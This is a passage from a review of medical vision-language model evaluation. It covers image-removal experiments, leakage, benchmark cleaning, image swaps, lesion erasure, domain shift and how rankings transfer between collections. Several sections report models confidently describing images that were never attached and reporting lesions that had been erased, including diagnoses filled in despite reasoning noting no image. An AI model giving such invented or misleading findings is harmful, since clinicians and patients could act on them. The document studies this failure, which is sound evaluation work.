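Removing the image also shows what a model writes when it has nothing to describe. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, each model confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a complete report of a normal chest radiograph. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, both with convincing detail. Telling the models to rely on the visual evidence made most of them confidently describe missing images more often.

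The invented findings also tended to be serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest radiograph, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a pathology image and a photograph of a mole, 200 times each, without attaching any image. Diseases were considerably more common in the replies than normal results, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so the experiment imitates software that sends such a prompt after an upload fails. A model would probably invent diagnoses less often for a user who forgot to attach an image.

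A single word can determine whether a model invents a diagnosis for a missing image. In *Hearsay* (2026), a Claude model diagnosed melanoma in 94% of replies when the prompt referred to a "skin mole" but refused every time when it said "skin lesion". The invented diagnoses also changed with the patient's demographic details. In the comparison where this effect was largest, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with reasoning that mentioned the missing image, but the model still filled in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that extracted only that field would omit the warning that there was no image.

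Asadi and colleagues then ran whole benchmarks without images and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. The average ratio was 70% to 80% across four models and six benchmarks, three of them medical. Lucky guesses count toward both accuracies, which raises the ratio. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Subtracting 20 points from both scores to account for guessing lowers the ratio to 57%, so the model still achieved more than half of its above-chance accuracy from the text alone.

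The wording of the prompt also affects the results of an ablation. GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Benchmark designers often use such a prompt to find and delete questions that models can answer from the text, so they probably miss some. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model works in a different mode when it responds as if an image were present. They did not examine its internal workings, and an invitation to guess might instead make its answers more cautious.

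### ReXVQA and leakage

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest radiograph examinations from four US health systems. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model that could not process images on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On a held-out test set, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

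The small model had never seen a radiograph, so it must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers go together. Its result shows that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA without reading images. It doesn't show that the leading models got their scores that way, because they had not had the same training on the benchmark's questions. The radiologists hadn't either, and they were presumably trying to interpret the radiographs.

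Test material can also enter training data, which researchers call leakage. Developers train large models on text and images collected from the web, where questions and answers from many benchmarks are available. VQA-RAD, a popular radiology benchmark, takes its cases from a free online database. A model trained on a test question and its answer can repeat the answer without interpreting the image. Outsiders usually can't check for leakage because companies rarely publish their training data.

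The available evidence is therefore indirect. Asadi and colleagues found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. The model may have memorized some of the questions, or it may have learned only their general style. Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the result of the ReXVQA experiment, since the base model came out about nine months before the benchmark.

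Ablation can miss leakage. If a model has memorized an image and its diagnosis, its score drops when the image is removed, just as it would for a model that reads images well. Testing the model on new cases that were never online, or altering the image, can reveal the memorization.

### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for making existing benchmarks fairer. Each model is first tested without images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right and compare the models, with images, on the rest. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro, a general academic test.

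These percentages sound like the share of defective questions, but luck accounts for much of them. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (4/5)³ = 0.488

So the method would delete about 49% of even a perfect benchmark, on which no model could do better than guess without the image. If a share s of the questions contains usable clues and the models guess on all the others, the share deleted is s + (1 − s) × 0.488. Setting this equal to the observed figures gives s = 0.55 for MicroVQA and 0.50 for MedXpertQA-MM. By this rough calculation, about half of the questions have a clue that at least one model could use, although the method deleted about three quarters. If MMMU-Pro has four options per question, as Asadi and colleagues describe, chance alone would remove 58% of it. Guessing could also account for part of a result from Ahmed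 and colleagues, who found that for 46% of their questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image.

Cleaning also distorts the scores on the questions that remain. On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, accuracy with images was 15.4% for GPT-5.1, 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, down from more than 60% on the full test. With so few questions the margin of error is about 5 points, so all three scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing. But the method deletes every question that any of the three models answered correctly without the image, so the remaining questions are only those that all three got wrong without it. The low scores therefore don't show that the models get nothing from microscope images. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores have no absolute meaning and recommend using them only to compare the models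 that took part. Cleaning changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

### Swapping the image

Swapping the image avoids several of these problems because the model still receives a medical image, but one that calls for a different answer. In 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

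Gu and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy as a sign that the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers. But the result is also some of the best evidence in their study that the models use images. A model that ignored the image would keep giving the old answer and score close to zero, and random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 chose the new correct answer about half the time. The team acknowledges that the replacement images, which came from an online image search, may have been harder to interpret than the originals.

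In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used swaps on a larger scale. They tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions drawn from MIMIC-CXR and related collections. Two of the systems were language models that received only the question. One of these, a text-only version of MedGemma, scored 55.3%, ahead of two multimodal models that had the radiographs. It strongly tended to answer yes, scoring 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present but 46.4% on 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers.

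The team replaced each film with one from another patient that had the same label for the finding in question, and separately with one that had the opposite label. A model that uses the film should usually keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. The figures below are the shares of originally correct answers that changed.

| Model | Same label | Opposite label |
|---|---|---|
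| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the columns is the useful measure. Gemma's answers clearly followed the finding, or something that accompanies it, such as a tube or another disease. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed, and LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Even the better models kept about half of their correct answers when the new film had the opposite label, which should have made those answers wrong. Mislabeled films may account for some of this, because a swap involving one may not change the finding.

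Lotfinia and colleagues also show why removing the image can give misleading results. When they replaced the radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that use images always said no when they answered. Their accuracy was therefore the share of questions whose correct answer was no. The same models would appear independent of the image if many patients in the benchmark were healthy, and reliant on it if many were sick.

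The team also placed a black rectangle over the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the three models' correct answers, depending on the model. A rectangle of the same size in a comparable position elsewhere changed 10% to 15%. Covering the finding therefore had more effect than covering another area, but the models still gave most of their correct answers with the marked evidence hidden. This isn't necessarily a fault, because there is often useful evidence outside the rectangle. Two radiologists who read masked films changed 38% and 13% of their own correct answers.

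High confidence did not mean that an answer depended on the marked region. Qwen3-VL gave an average probability of 82% to correct answers that changed when the region was covered, and 94% to those that didn't. A hospital that trusted only the most confident answers could favor the ones that depend least on the visible finding.

### Erasing the finding

Another patient's film differs in many ways besides the finding. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, narrowed the change to the lesion itself. They used software to paint over 219 lesions in colonoscopy pictures, radiographs, ultrasound images, and MRI and CT scans, filling each gap with plausible tissue. For comparison, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone. Their measure, the evidence sensitivity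 gap (ESG), is

ESG = (share of erased images where the model does not confirm the lesion) − (the same share for images with the comparison edit)

A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and so does a model that answers "absent" whenever it detects signs of editing.

The test included nine recent commercial models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They were right on 83% to 89% of the images that contained a lesion. After the lesion was removed, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of images, with ESG between 0.27 and 0.47. When the image was a uniform gray rectangle, all nine asked for a better image and none reported a finding, so a test that only removed the image would have missed these false reports.

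However, when a radiologist and a gastroenterologist reviewed 36 of the erased images without knowing which images the team had edited, they still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the models reported the lesion 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. The rate also depended on how the question was worded. In colonoscopy, models reported 27% of erased polyps when the question mentioned a polyp and 52% when it asked about any abnormality, though in the second case they may sometimes have noticed something else.

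Gurram and colleagues also used 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames. The two frames in each pair came from the same video, one with a polyp and one without. Gemini 4 Argon answered "absent" or passed the decision to a doctor for 79% of the frames without a polyp and 32% of the frames with one. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 68% and 36%. A model that ignored the image would have the same figure for both. Both models use the image, but they miss many polyps and report many that aren't there.

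The team then trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased images. In the main test it reported 9.6% of erased lesions as present, far fewer than any commercial model, and found about as many real ones. On the unedited colonoscopy pairs it was no better than the model it started from. On 48 films with a pneumothorax from a collection it had not trained on, it answered "absent" every time, probably because its training had included very few positive examples. A later version, which also trained on unedited frames and more pneumothorax films, did considerably better on colonoscopy pairs from a new hospital. Developers can train a model for a stress test as they can for an ordinary benchmark, so a good result on a stress test is convincing only if it carries over to unedited images.

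### Whether written reasoning shows that the model looked

The experiments without images show that a model's description of a finding, such as a shadow in the left lung, is not reliable evidence that the model looked at the film. In *Mirage*, models wrote the same kind of description when there was no film, and nothing in the text marked it as invented. The small text-only model trained on ReXVQA also produced explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

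Gu and colleagues found similar problems when the image was present. They read models' explanations by hand and saw that some correct answers relied on features not in the image. In other cases, the model misread the image and then reasoned carefully from that mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on NEJM and VQA-RAD questions for every model except o4-mini.

*OpenMedReason* (2026) provides the best evidence that a model's reasoning can reveal a missing image, at least when the grader knows what the image should show. It graded the reasoning of five models against a checklist for each case, first with the real image and then with a blank one. With the blank image, accuracy fell by roughly 25%, but the reasoning score fell by 30% to 51%, with the largest losses in points for describing the image and connecting it to the diagnosis. A doctor who reads the explanation without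 looking at the image has no such checklist, and one who does look can judge the answer directly.

### How far the criticism goes

Using the text can be defended as good medicine. Radiologists read films with the patient's history in mind, and a model that recognizes a disease from a well-written history has done something useful. This is a fair defense of GPT-5's JAMA score, but it doesn't cover clues in the answer options, which are absent in clinical practice. Whether it covers use of the history depends on the model's intended use. If a hospital wants a second opinion on the image, the radiologist already has the history, so a model that mostly repeats what the history suggests adds little and could reinforce a mistake. Gurram and colleagues report that one model's accuracy fell steeply when Buckley and colleagues (2026) added misleading clinical descriptions to published case challenges.

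Asadi and colleagues "do not claim that models never use images", only that current tests often can't show whether they did. On the questions in Lotfinia and colleagues' study that require the radiograph, the best multimodal model beat the text-only MedGemma by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), a real but not large advantage. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on 200 cases where the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

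Newer models also do better on stress tests. Gu and colleagues report this for their own tests, and GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o on the 175 image-dependent questions when both had the images. The commercial models of late 2026 asked for a better image when they received a gray rectangle, whereas the models in *Mirage* often invented an image. The instructions may explain part of that difference, because Gurram and colleagues' prompt listed asking for a better image as a possible reply and the basic *Mirage* prompt did not. Better handling of missing images is also little evidence of progress on the harder case, in which the lesion has been erased from the image. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the nine commercial models on that test, still reported 41% of the erased lesions.

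## Whether scores carry over to other hospitals, scanners and patients

A model can use the image properly and still do worse at another hospital, because the cases there differ from those it was trained or tested on. Researchers call this difference domain shift, and it takes three main forms.

A different scanner, more bedside films or a patient who moves during imaging can change how the same disease looks. The frequency of disease may also change, as it does when software tested on emergency patients is used in a screening clinic.

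Labels may also differ in meaning between collections, so that the same film would count as positive in one and negative in another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used two collections of COVID-19 radiographs that differed in this way. One drew mostly on scientific publications, which probably favor films with visible disease. Labels in the other came from a PCR or antibody test, so it could include infected people with clear lungs. A model could read both sets equally well and still score lower on the second.

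### How disease frequency changes what a positive answer means

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity wherever it is used. The table shows its answers for 1,000 patients at three levels of prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

| Prevalence | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
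| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 90% |

The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At 2% prevalence, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. About five of every six alarms are false, although the model is the same. Accuracy stays at 90% because the model correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, whatever the mix.

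When a model's sensitivity and specificity differ, a change in prevalence can raise its accuracy while lowering its PPV. The invented pneumothorax model described earlier, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, had 93.5% accuracy and a PPV of 64% at 10% prevalence. At 2% prevalence, its accuracy would rise to 94.7% and its PPV would fall to 25%.

Many test sets, including the one from MIMIC-CXR, contain far more disease than a clinic would see. A hospital can correct the PPV for its own prevalence with the formula, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They often change, because disease tends to be milder and harder to see in a screening clinic than in intensive care.

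### What happened to earlier image classifiers

Domain shift was a known problem before VLMs, when most medical imaging AI consisted of classifiers that gave a probability for each disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained one such classifier on chest films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and another on films from Mount Sinai Hospital. The NIH classifier had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH films and 0.695 on Mount Sinai films. The Mount Sinai classifier had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai films and 0.717 on NIH films. Neither did clearly worse on a third set of films, from Indiana, but only 39 of those 3,807 films showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

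A classifier trained on films from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test films, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals' films separately. The pooled score is higher because AUC compares pairs of films, one with pneumonia and one without. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so in about 73% of these pairs, the film with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A program could get all of those pairs right by recognizing the hospital and ignoring the lungs.

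Zech and colleagues found that ranking films only by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of films from each hospital. The pooled classifier's AUC was 0.815 in Indiana, where knowing the hospital did not help.

They also built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% at each hospital, performance was about the same in Indiana as on the pooled test. When it was 9% at one and 1% at the other, the pooled score rose but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Predicted probabilities carried over even less well than rankings. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, ranged from 0.047 when the Mount Sinai classifier was tested on NIH films to 10.4 when the NIH classifier was tested on Mount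 Sinai films.

Many teams building COVID-19 classifiers took positive chest X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any visible difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. When DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers this way and tested them on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, predictive performance fell by half. The classifiers had learned to use the position of the patient's shoulders and the "L" and "R" markers that technicians place on X-rays. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. The drop remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labeling did not explain it.

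Less obvious cues can have the same effect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 chest X-rays and found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public set assembled by computer scientists. It found no such shortcuts in the three sets curated by medical professionals.

An external test does not catch every shortcut, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues' networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both places, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. A model can also lose accuracy without moving to another hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024)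 tested a COVID-19 classifier on two groups of patients from one institution, with data collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first group and 0.67 on the second.

### Differences between groups of patients

An average score can also hide poor performance for some patients. The review *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* cites work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who found that algorithms trained on three large public chest X-ray collections underdiagnosed underserved patients. Wrongly reporting "no finding" is particularly harmful for people who already have trouble getting a second appointment.

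Developers can try to remove such gaps during training. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the concern that classifiers infer a patient's demographic group from the image and use it as a shortcut. The study covered radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, and included six chest X-ray collections from around the world. Correcting for the shortcut could make a classifier fair on data like its training data, but that fairness did not reliably carry over to new hospitals, so fairness results, like accuracy results, may not apply beyond the setting where they were measured.

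The main benchmarks for VLMs provide little evidence on whether scores carry over to different groups of patients. *MMBU* labels each image with 13 attributes, including the type of scan, the stain and the institution, but not the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Measuring accuracy within a group also takes many patients. If the true sensitivity is 90%, an estimate from 50 diseased patients in one group has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. At a prevalence of 2%, finding those 50 means testing about 2,500 patients from that group.

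### Blurred, noisy and rotated images

Clinical images often have flaws that benchmark images usually lack. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) measured how such flaws affect five families of model, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma. They added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation to 200 brain MRI scans, 200 retinal scans and 200 chest radiographs. Half the images of each type showed disease. The weakly distorted images were still readable, but nobody could reliably make a diagnosis from the strongly distorted ones, so the right response to those was to report poor quality.

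| | Brain MRI | Retinal scan | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 64.5% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| Relative change with weak artefacts | −3.3% | −9.1% | −10.5% |
| Strong artefacts detected | 19.4% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

The average drops are small because the models had little accuracy to lose, since guessing alone would give 50%. Some individual results were much worse. BiomedCLIP, which matches images to short text labels, was the most accurate model on clean chest films at 76.0%, but weak noise reduced its accuracy to 46.6%, which is below chance. A hospital choosing a model by its accuracy on clean films would therefore have chosen one that failed on noisy ones.

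Some artefacts raised accuracy. Slight cropping improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in detecting brain tumors by 13.3% in relative terms, and uneven brightness improved GPT-4o's by 8.9%. Neither change adds information about the tumor. Most likely, the models were poorly adjusted to begin with, so a small change in either direction could help. When chest films were distorted, the Claude models found more of the diseased cases but were less accurate overall, probably because they mistook artefacts for disease.

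The failure to report poor quality is more worrying, because a doctor may act on a confident answer instead of repeating the bad scan. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of a set of badly distorted MRI scans as poor quality with an ordinary prompt, but only 5% with a prompt that demanded structured output, which hospital software often needs to fill in its forms.

Cheng and colleagues also tested real retinal photographs of varying quality, so their findings don't rest only on simulated noise. MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41% on the poorer but still readable photographs, mainly because it called many healthy eyes diseased. But it was the best at recognizing unreadable photographs, flagging 78% of them. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle bad scans better.

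Messy text can also lower accuracy. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) tested a medical model on questions with typing errors or irrelevant sentences, as a hurried clinician might write. Deleted characters lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 58.5%, and unrelated sentences lowered it from 63.7% to 57.6%. The paper's correction method reduced both losses to less than one percentage point, so this weakness looks fairly easy to fix.

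### Whether a rank on one collection predicts the rank on another

Even if every model scores lower at a new hospital, a benchmark could still help in choosing one if the best model on the benchmark is also the best elsewhere. We can check this with *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports that scored the same 16 models on four collections. Three are public: MIMIC-CXR, IU-Xray from Indiana, and CheXpert Plus from Stanford. The fourth is a private set of 10,000 examinations from 67 US sites, which developers could not have trained on. The table gives the ranks of seven models by RadCliQ, the leaderboard's default metric.

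| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray | CheXpert Plus | Private set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| MAIRA-2 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| VLCI, trained on IU-Xray | 13 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| CheXpertPlus, trained on Stanford and MIMIC-CXR films | 2 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| VLCI, trained on MIMIC-CXR | 10 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| CheXagent | 6 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| LLM-CXR | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two rankings:

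ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. For the 16 models, the ranking on the private set has a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on IU-Xray, 0.54 with CheXpert Plus and 0.51 with MIMIC-CXR. The CheXpert Plus figure is uncertain because only 62 Stanford examinations had the findings section that the models had to write. The MIMIC-CXR figure is also uncertain because there are only 16 models, and its 95% interval is from about 0 to 0.8.

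Much of the disagreement arises because models do better on data from the collection they were trained on. The two versions of VLCI differ only in their training data, and each did better on the collection that supplied it. Three of the 16 models were trained on Indiana reports, and leaving them out raises the correlation between MIMIC-CXR and the private set to 0.67. When some models were trained on data from the same collection as the benchmark, the ranking partly reflects how well they learned one hospital's practices.

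How well scores carry over also depends on the metric. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models in a later competition on the same four collections. The correlation between scores on MIMIC-CXR and scores on the private set was 0.44 with RadCliQ but about 0.74 with FineRadScore, which has a language model list the corrections a draft needs. RadCliQ is sensitive to wording, so some of the apparent failure to carry over may be due to differences in how radiologists write. However, FineRadScore did not separate the models well on MIMIC-CXR, where all but one scored between 0.341 and 0.365.

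Within the private set, the models' ranks changed from site to site. MedVersa came first at several of the 30 sites in the comparison and between 17th and 20th at three others. Chance must account for some of this, because the 67 sites supplied an average of only about 150 examinations each and many models had similar scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training data make a model steadier, but their results are mixed, since Libra, which they describe as trained on less varied data, was among the steadiest.

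The mix of patients has a more predictable effect. By automated grading, MAIRA-2's drafts had no significant error for 92% of normal examinations and 42% of abnormal ones. At those rates, 82% of drafts would have no significant error at a clinic where 80% of films are normal, compared with 57% at a hospital where 30% are normal. Rankings can shift for the same reason. MoERad-IU ranked first by RadCliQ on the whole private set, mostly because of its results on normal films. Zhang and colleagues ranked it 13th by FineRadScore on the abnormal films, which are usually the ones where a hospital needs a good draft.

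### Gains on old benchmarks and on new images

Training a general-purpose model further on medical material usually raises its scores on the established medical benchmarks, but developers tend to include those benchmarks' own training data. *MMBU* (June 2026, revised that autumn) tests whether the gains extend to less familiar images. It draws on 410 datasets and leaves out those that developers frequently use to train medical models. It compares adapted models with the general-purpose models they were built from, on three older benchmarks (PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE) and on matching parts of the new collection.

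On the older benchmarks, every adapted model did better than the general-purpose model it started from. On the new images, OctoMed still did better, MedGemma did about the same, and the two Lingshu models did worse. OctoMed and the smaller Lingshu started from the same model, so the difference between them must come from how their developers trained them further. On multiple-choice questions about whole images across the full benchmark, their shared starting model had an F1 of 0.249, OctoMed 0.351 and the smaller Lingshu 0.150, while random guessing gave 0.199. A model that does worse than guessing usually has a problem other than misreading images, and MMBU's scoring program counted any reply it could not interpret as an error.

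One plausible explanation for the unequal gains is that the adapted models had seen material closely related to the old tests. MMBU does not establish this, because the old and new questions also differ in other ways. Adaptation improved the models less than the older benchmarks suggest. In head-to-head comparisons on the new questions, ties were the most common result. MedGemma beat the model it was adapted from on 18.7% of questions and lost on 13.4%.

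*Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit with contrastive models. Without further training, three medical models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.76 on microscope slides of lymph nodes, while CLIP, a general-purpose model, had 0.53. On photographs of skin lesions, CLIP had 0.72 and the medical models had 0.54 to 0.67. But LLaVA-Med still beat its general-purpose counterpart on questions about a type of retinal image that was new to it, scoring 65% against 45% on yes-or-no questions.

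The strongest general-purpose models also score low on MMBU. Claude Opus 5.5 had a mean accuracy of 0.453 across eight tasks, and GPT-6 Astra had 0.425. Tasks that require drawing boxes around objects or naming findings without a list of options pull the mean down. Opus 5.5 answered 58% of the multiple-choice questions about whole images correctly, but only 32% when it had to supply the answer itself.

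MMBU keeps part of its hardest material private to prevent leakage. All nine models tested on both the public and private parts did worse on the private questions, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. MMBU warns against treating this gap as a pure measure of difficulty, because the two parts draw on different sources. For the same reason, the gap does not prove that the models had already seen the public questions. The private part includes license-restricted images that the public part lacks, and those images may be harder.

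### Teaching cases and routine cases

Published teaching cases differ from a hospital's daily work in several ways. RadM-Bench, a radiology benchmark from China, compares 360 cases from Eurorad, a European teaching collection in English, with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Rare diseases made up 45.6% of the teaching cases and 8.6% of the routine ones, although the official list of rare diseases differed between the sets. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), ten models each proposed five diagnoses per case. Two radiologists graded every diagnosis from 0 to 3, and diagnoses lower on the list counted for less, so a complete diagnosis in second place earned 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

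| Model, with history and selected images | Teaching cases | Routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.48 | 0.75 |

o3 scored more than twice as high as InternVL3 on the teaching cases, but the two were almost level on the routine cases. The large gains from reasoning before answering also disappeared on the routine cases, where the reasoning version of Gemini scored slightly lower than the non-reasoning version after beating it on the teaching cases.

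Case difficulty alone can't explain why the American models lost points on the routine cases, because the Chinese models gained. The Chinese text doesn't explain the drop either. When the team translated the Chinese histories into English and ran the models again, all ten scored lower, including those trained mainly on English, and o3's score from the history alone fell from 0.59 to 0.40. This test is imperfect because machine translation may have lost clinical details. There are other possible explanations. For instance, the commercial models may have seen the Eurorad cases on the web, and the Chinese models may have trained on records from similar hospitals.

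Nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching set when they had only the written history. Histories in teaching cases probably include the details that point to an unusual diagnosis. In the routine set, seven of the ten did better on common diseases, although that set had only 31 rare cases.

For the scores above, a radiologist had also picked the most informative slices from each scan, which nobody would do for a model reading scans as they arrive in the clinic. When the models received the full series at the higher of two sampling rates, all eight that could process it scored 5% to 31% lower than with the selected slices. The best models now available are newer than those in this study and may search a full scan more successfully, but any benchmark that supplies one well-chosen slice may still overstate how well a model would perform in the clinic.

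### When better scores do carry over

Benchmark scores can still be useful predictors, because in many comparisons the models that do better on one collection also do better on another, even if every score drops. The nine models tested on MMBU's hard questions rank almost the same on the public and private parts, with only one pair of neighbors swapping places and a rank correlation of 0.98. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compared four image classifiers on a public collection from Guangzhou and on films from a hospital in Hainan. The average F1 fell by as much as 0.19, but the same classifier was best on both sets. Some of the drop may be due to a change in the labels, since the Hainan hospital used pathogen tests together with imaging and clinical signs to tell viral from bacterial pneumonia.

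One would expect this if models differ mainly in general ability, because a model that is better at detecting faint shadows should detect them on anyone's films. The pattern is easiest to find when the models range from poor to good and none has a particular advantage on either test, which is roughly true of the general-purpose models on MMBU. MMBU's two parts also cover the same kinds of task, so moving between them is an easier test than moving to a new hospital.

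The pattern weakens when the models are close in ability. In the 2024 ReXrank results, GPT-4V and LLM-CXR are near the bottom on every collection, which raises the correlation between collections. Without those two models, the correlation between MIMIC-CXR and the private set falls from 0.51 to 0.27. A hospital is unlikely to consider the two weakest models, and the MIMIC-CXR ranking would have been a poor guide for choosing among the models that all do reasonably well.

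A higher score may also fail to carry over when a model improves by learning something specific to the test. Zech and colleagues' classifiers did this when they learned which hospital had more pneumonia, and the Lingshu models may have done it with the older benchmarks. More training can produce a mild version of the same effect. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a model on increasing shares of a collection of cell images, then tested it on clean and corrupted copies. Increasing the share from 1% to 7% raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on clean images and from 31% to 45% on corrupted ones. Increasing it from 7% to 10% raised clean accuracy to 80% but lowered corrupted accuracy to 43%. The drop is small and comes from one collection, but a developer who looked only at the clean images would have chosen the model trained on 10%.

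## Expert grading of model output on unpublished cases

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own unpublished cases and asking radiologists to grade the results. A model is unlikely to have memorized images that were never online, and radiologists can judge how much an error matters, which most automatic metrics can't. But because the patients were treated long before the grading began, the grade is still an opinion about what effect an error could have had.

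### How blinded review works

Investigators start with a rule for choosing cases, such as including every adult who came to the emergency department with a fever and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. The rule largely determines how hard the test is. Requiring a CT scan improves the reference standard but skews the sample toward sicker patients, because doctors are more likely to scan them.

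The investigators then have the models write reports, mix them with the radiologists' original reports, and hide from the graders who wrote each one. The radiologists' reports are needed for comparison because graders reject many of those too.

Graders can sometimes tell who or what wrote a report even when the names are hidden. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, graders had trouble telling the reports of Janus-Pro-CXR, a model adapted to chest films, from the original reports, but they easily recognized those of ChatGPT-4o and the unadapted Janus-Pro. The adapted model also got much higher quality scores, and it is hard to know how much of that lead came from its reports reading like a radiologist's.

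Many studies borrow their grades from RADPEER, a scale that the American College of Radiology developed so that radiologists could check one another's work.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The grader agrees with the report |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to matter clinically |
| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to matter |
| 3a | Unacceptable miss, unlikely to matter |
| 3b | Unacceptable miss, likely to matter |

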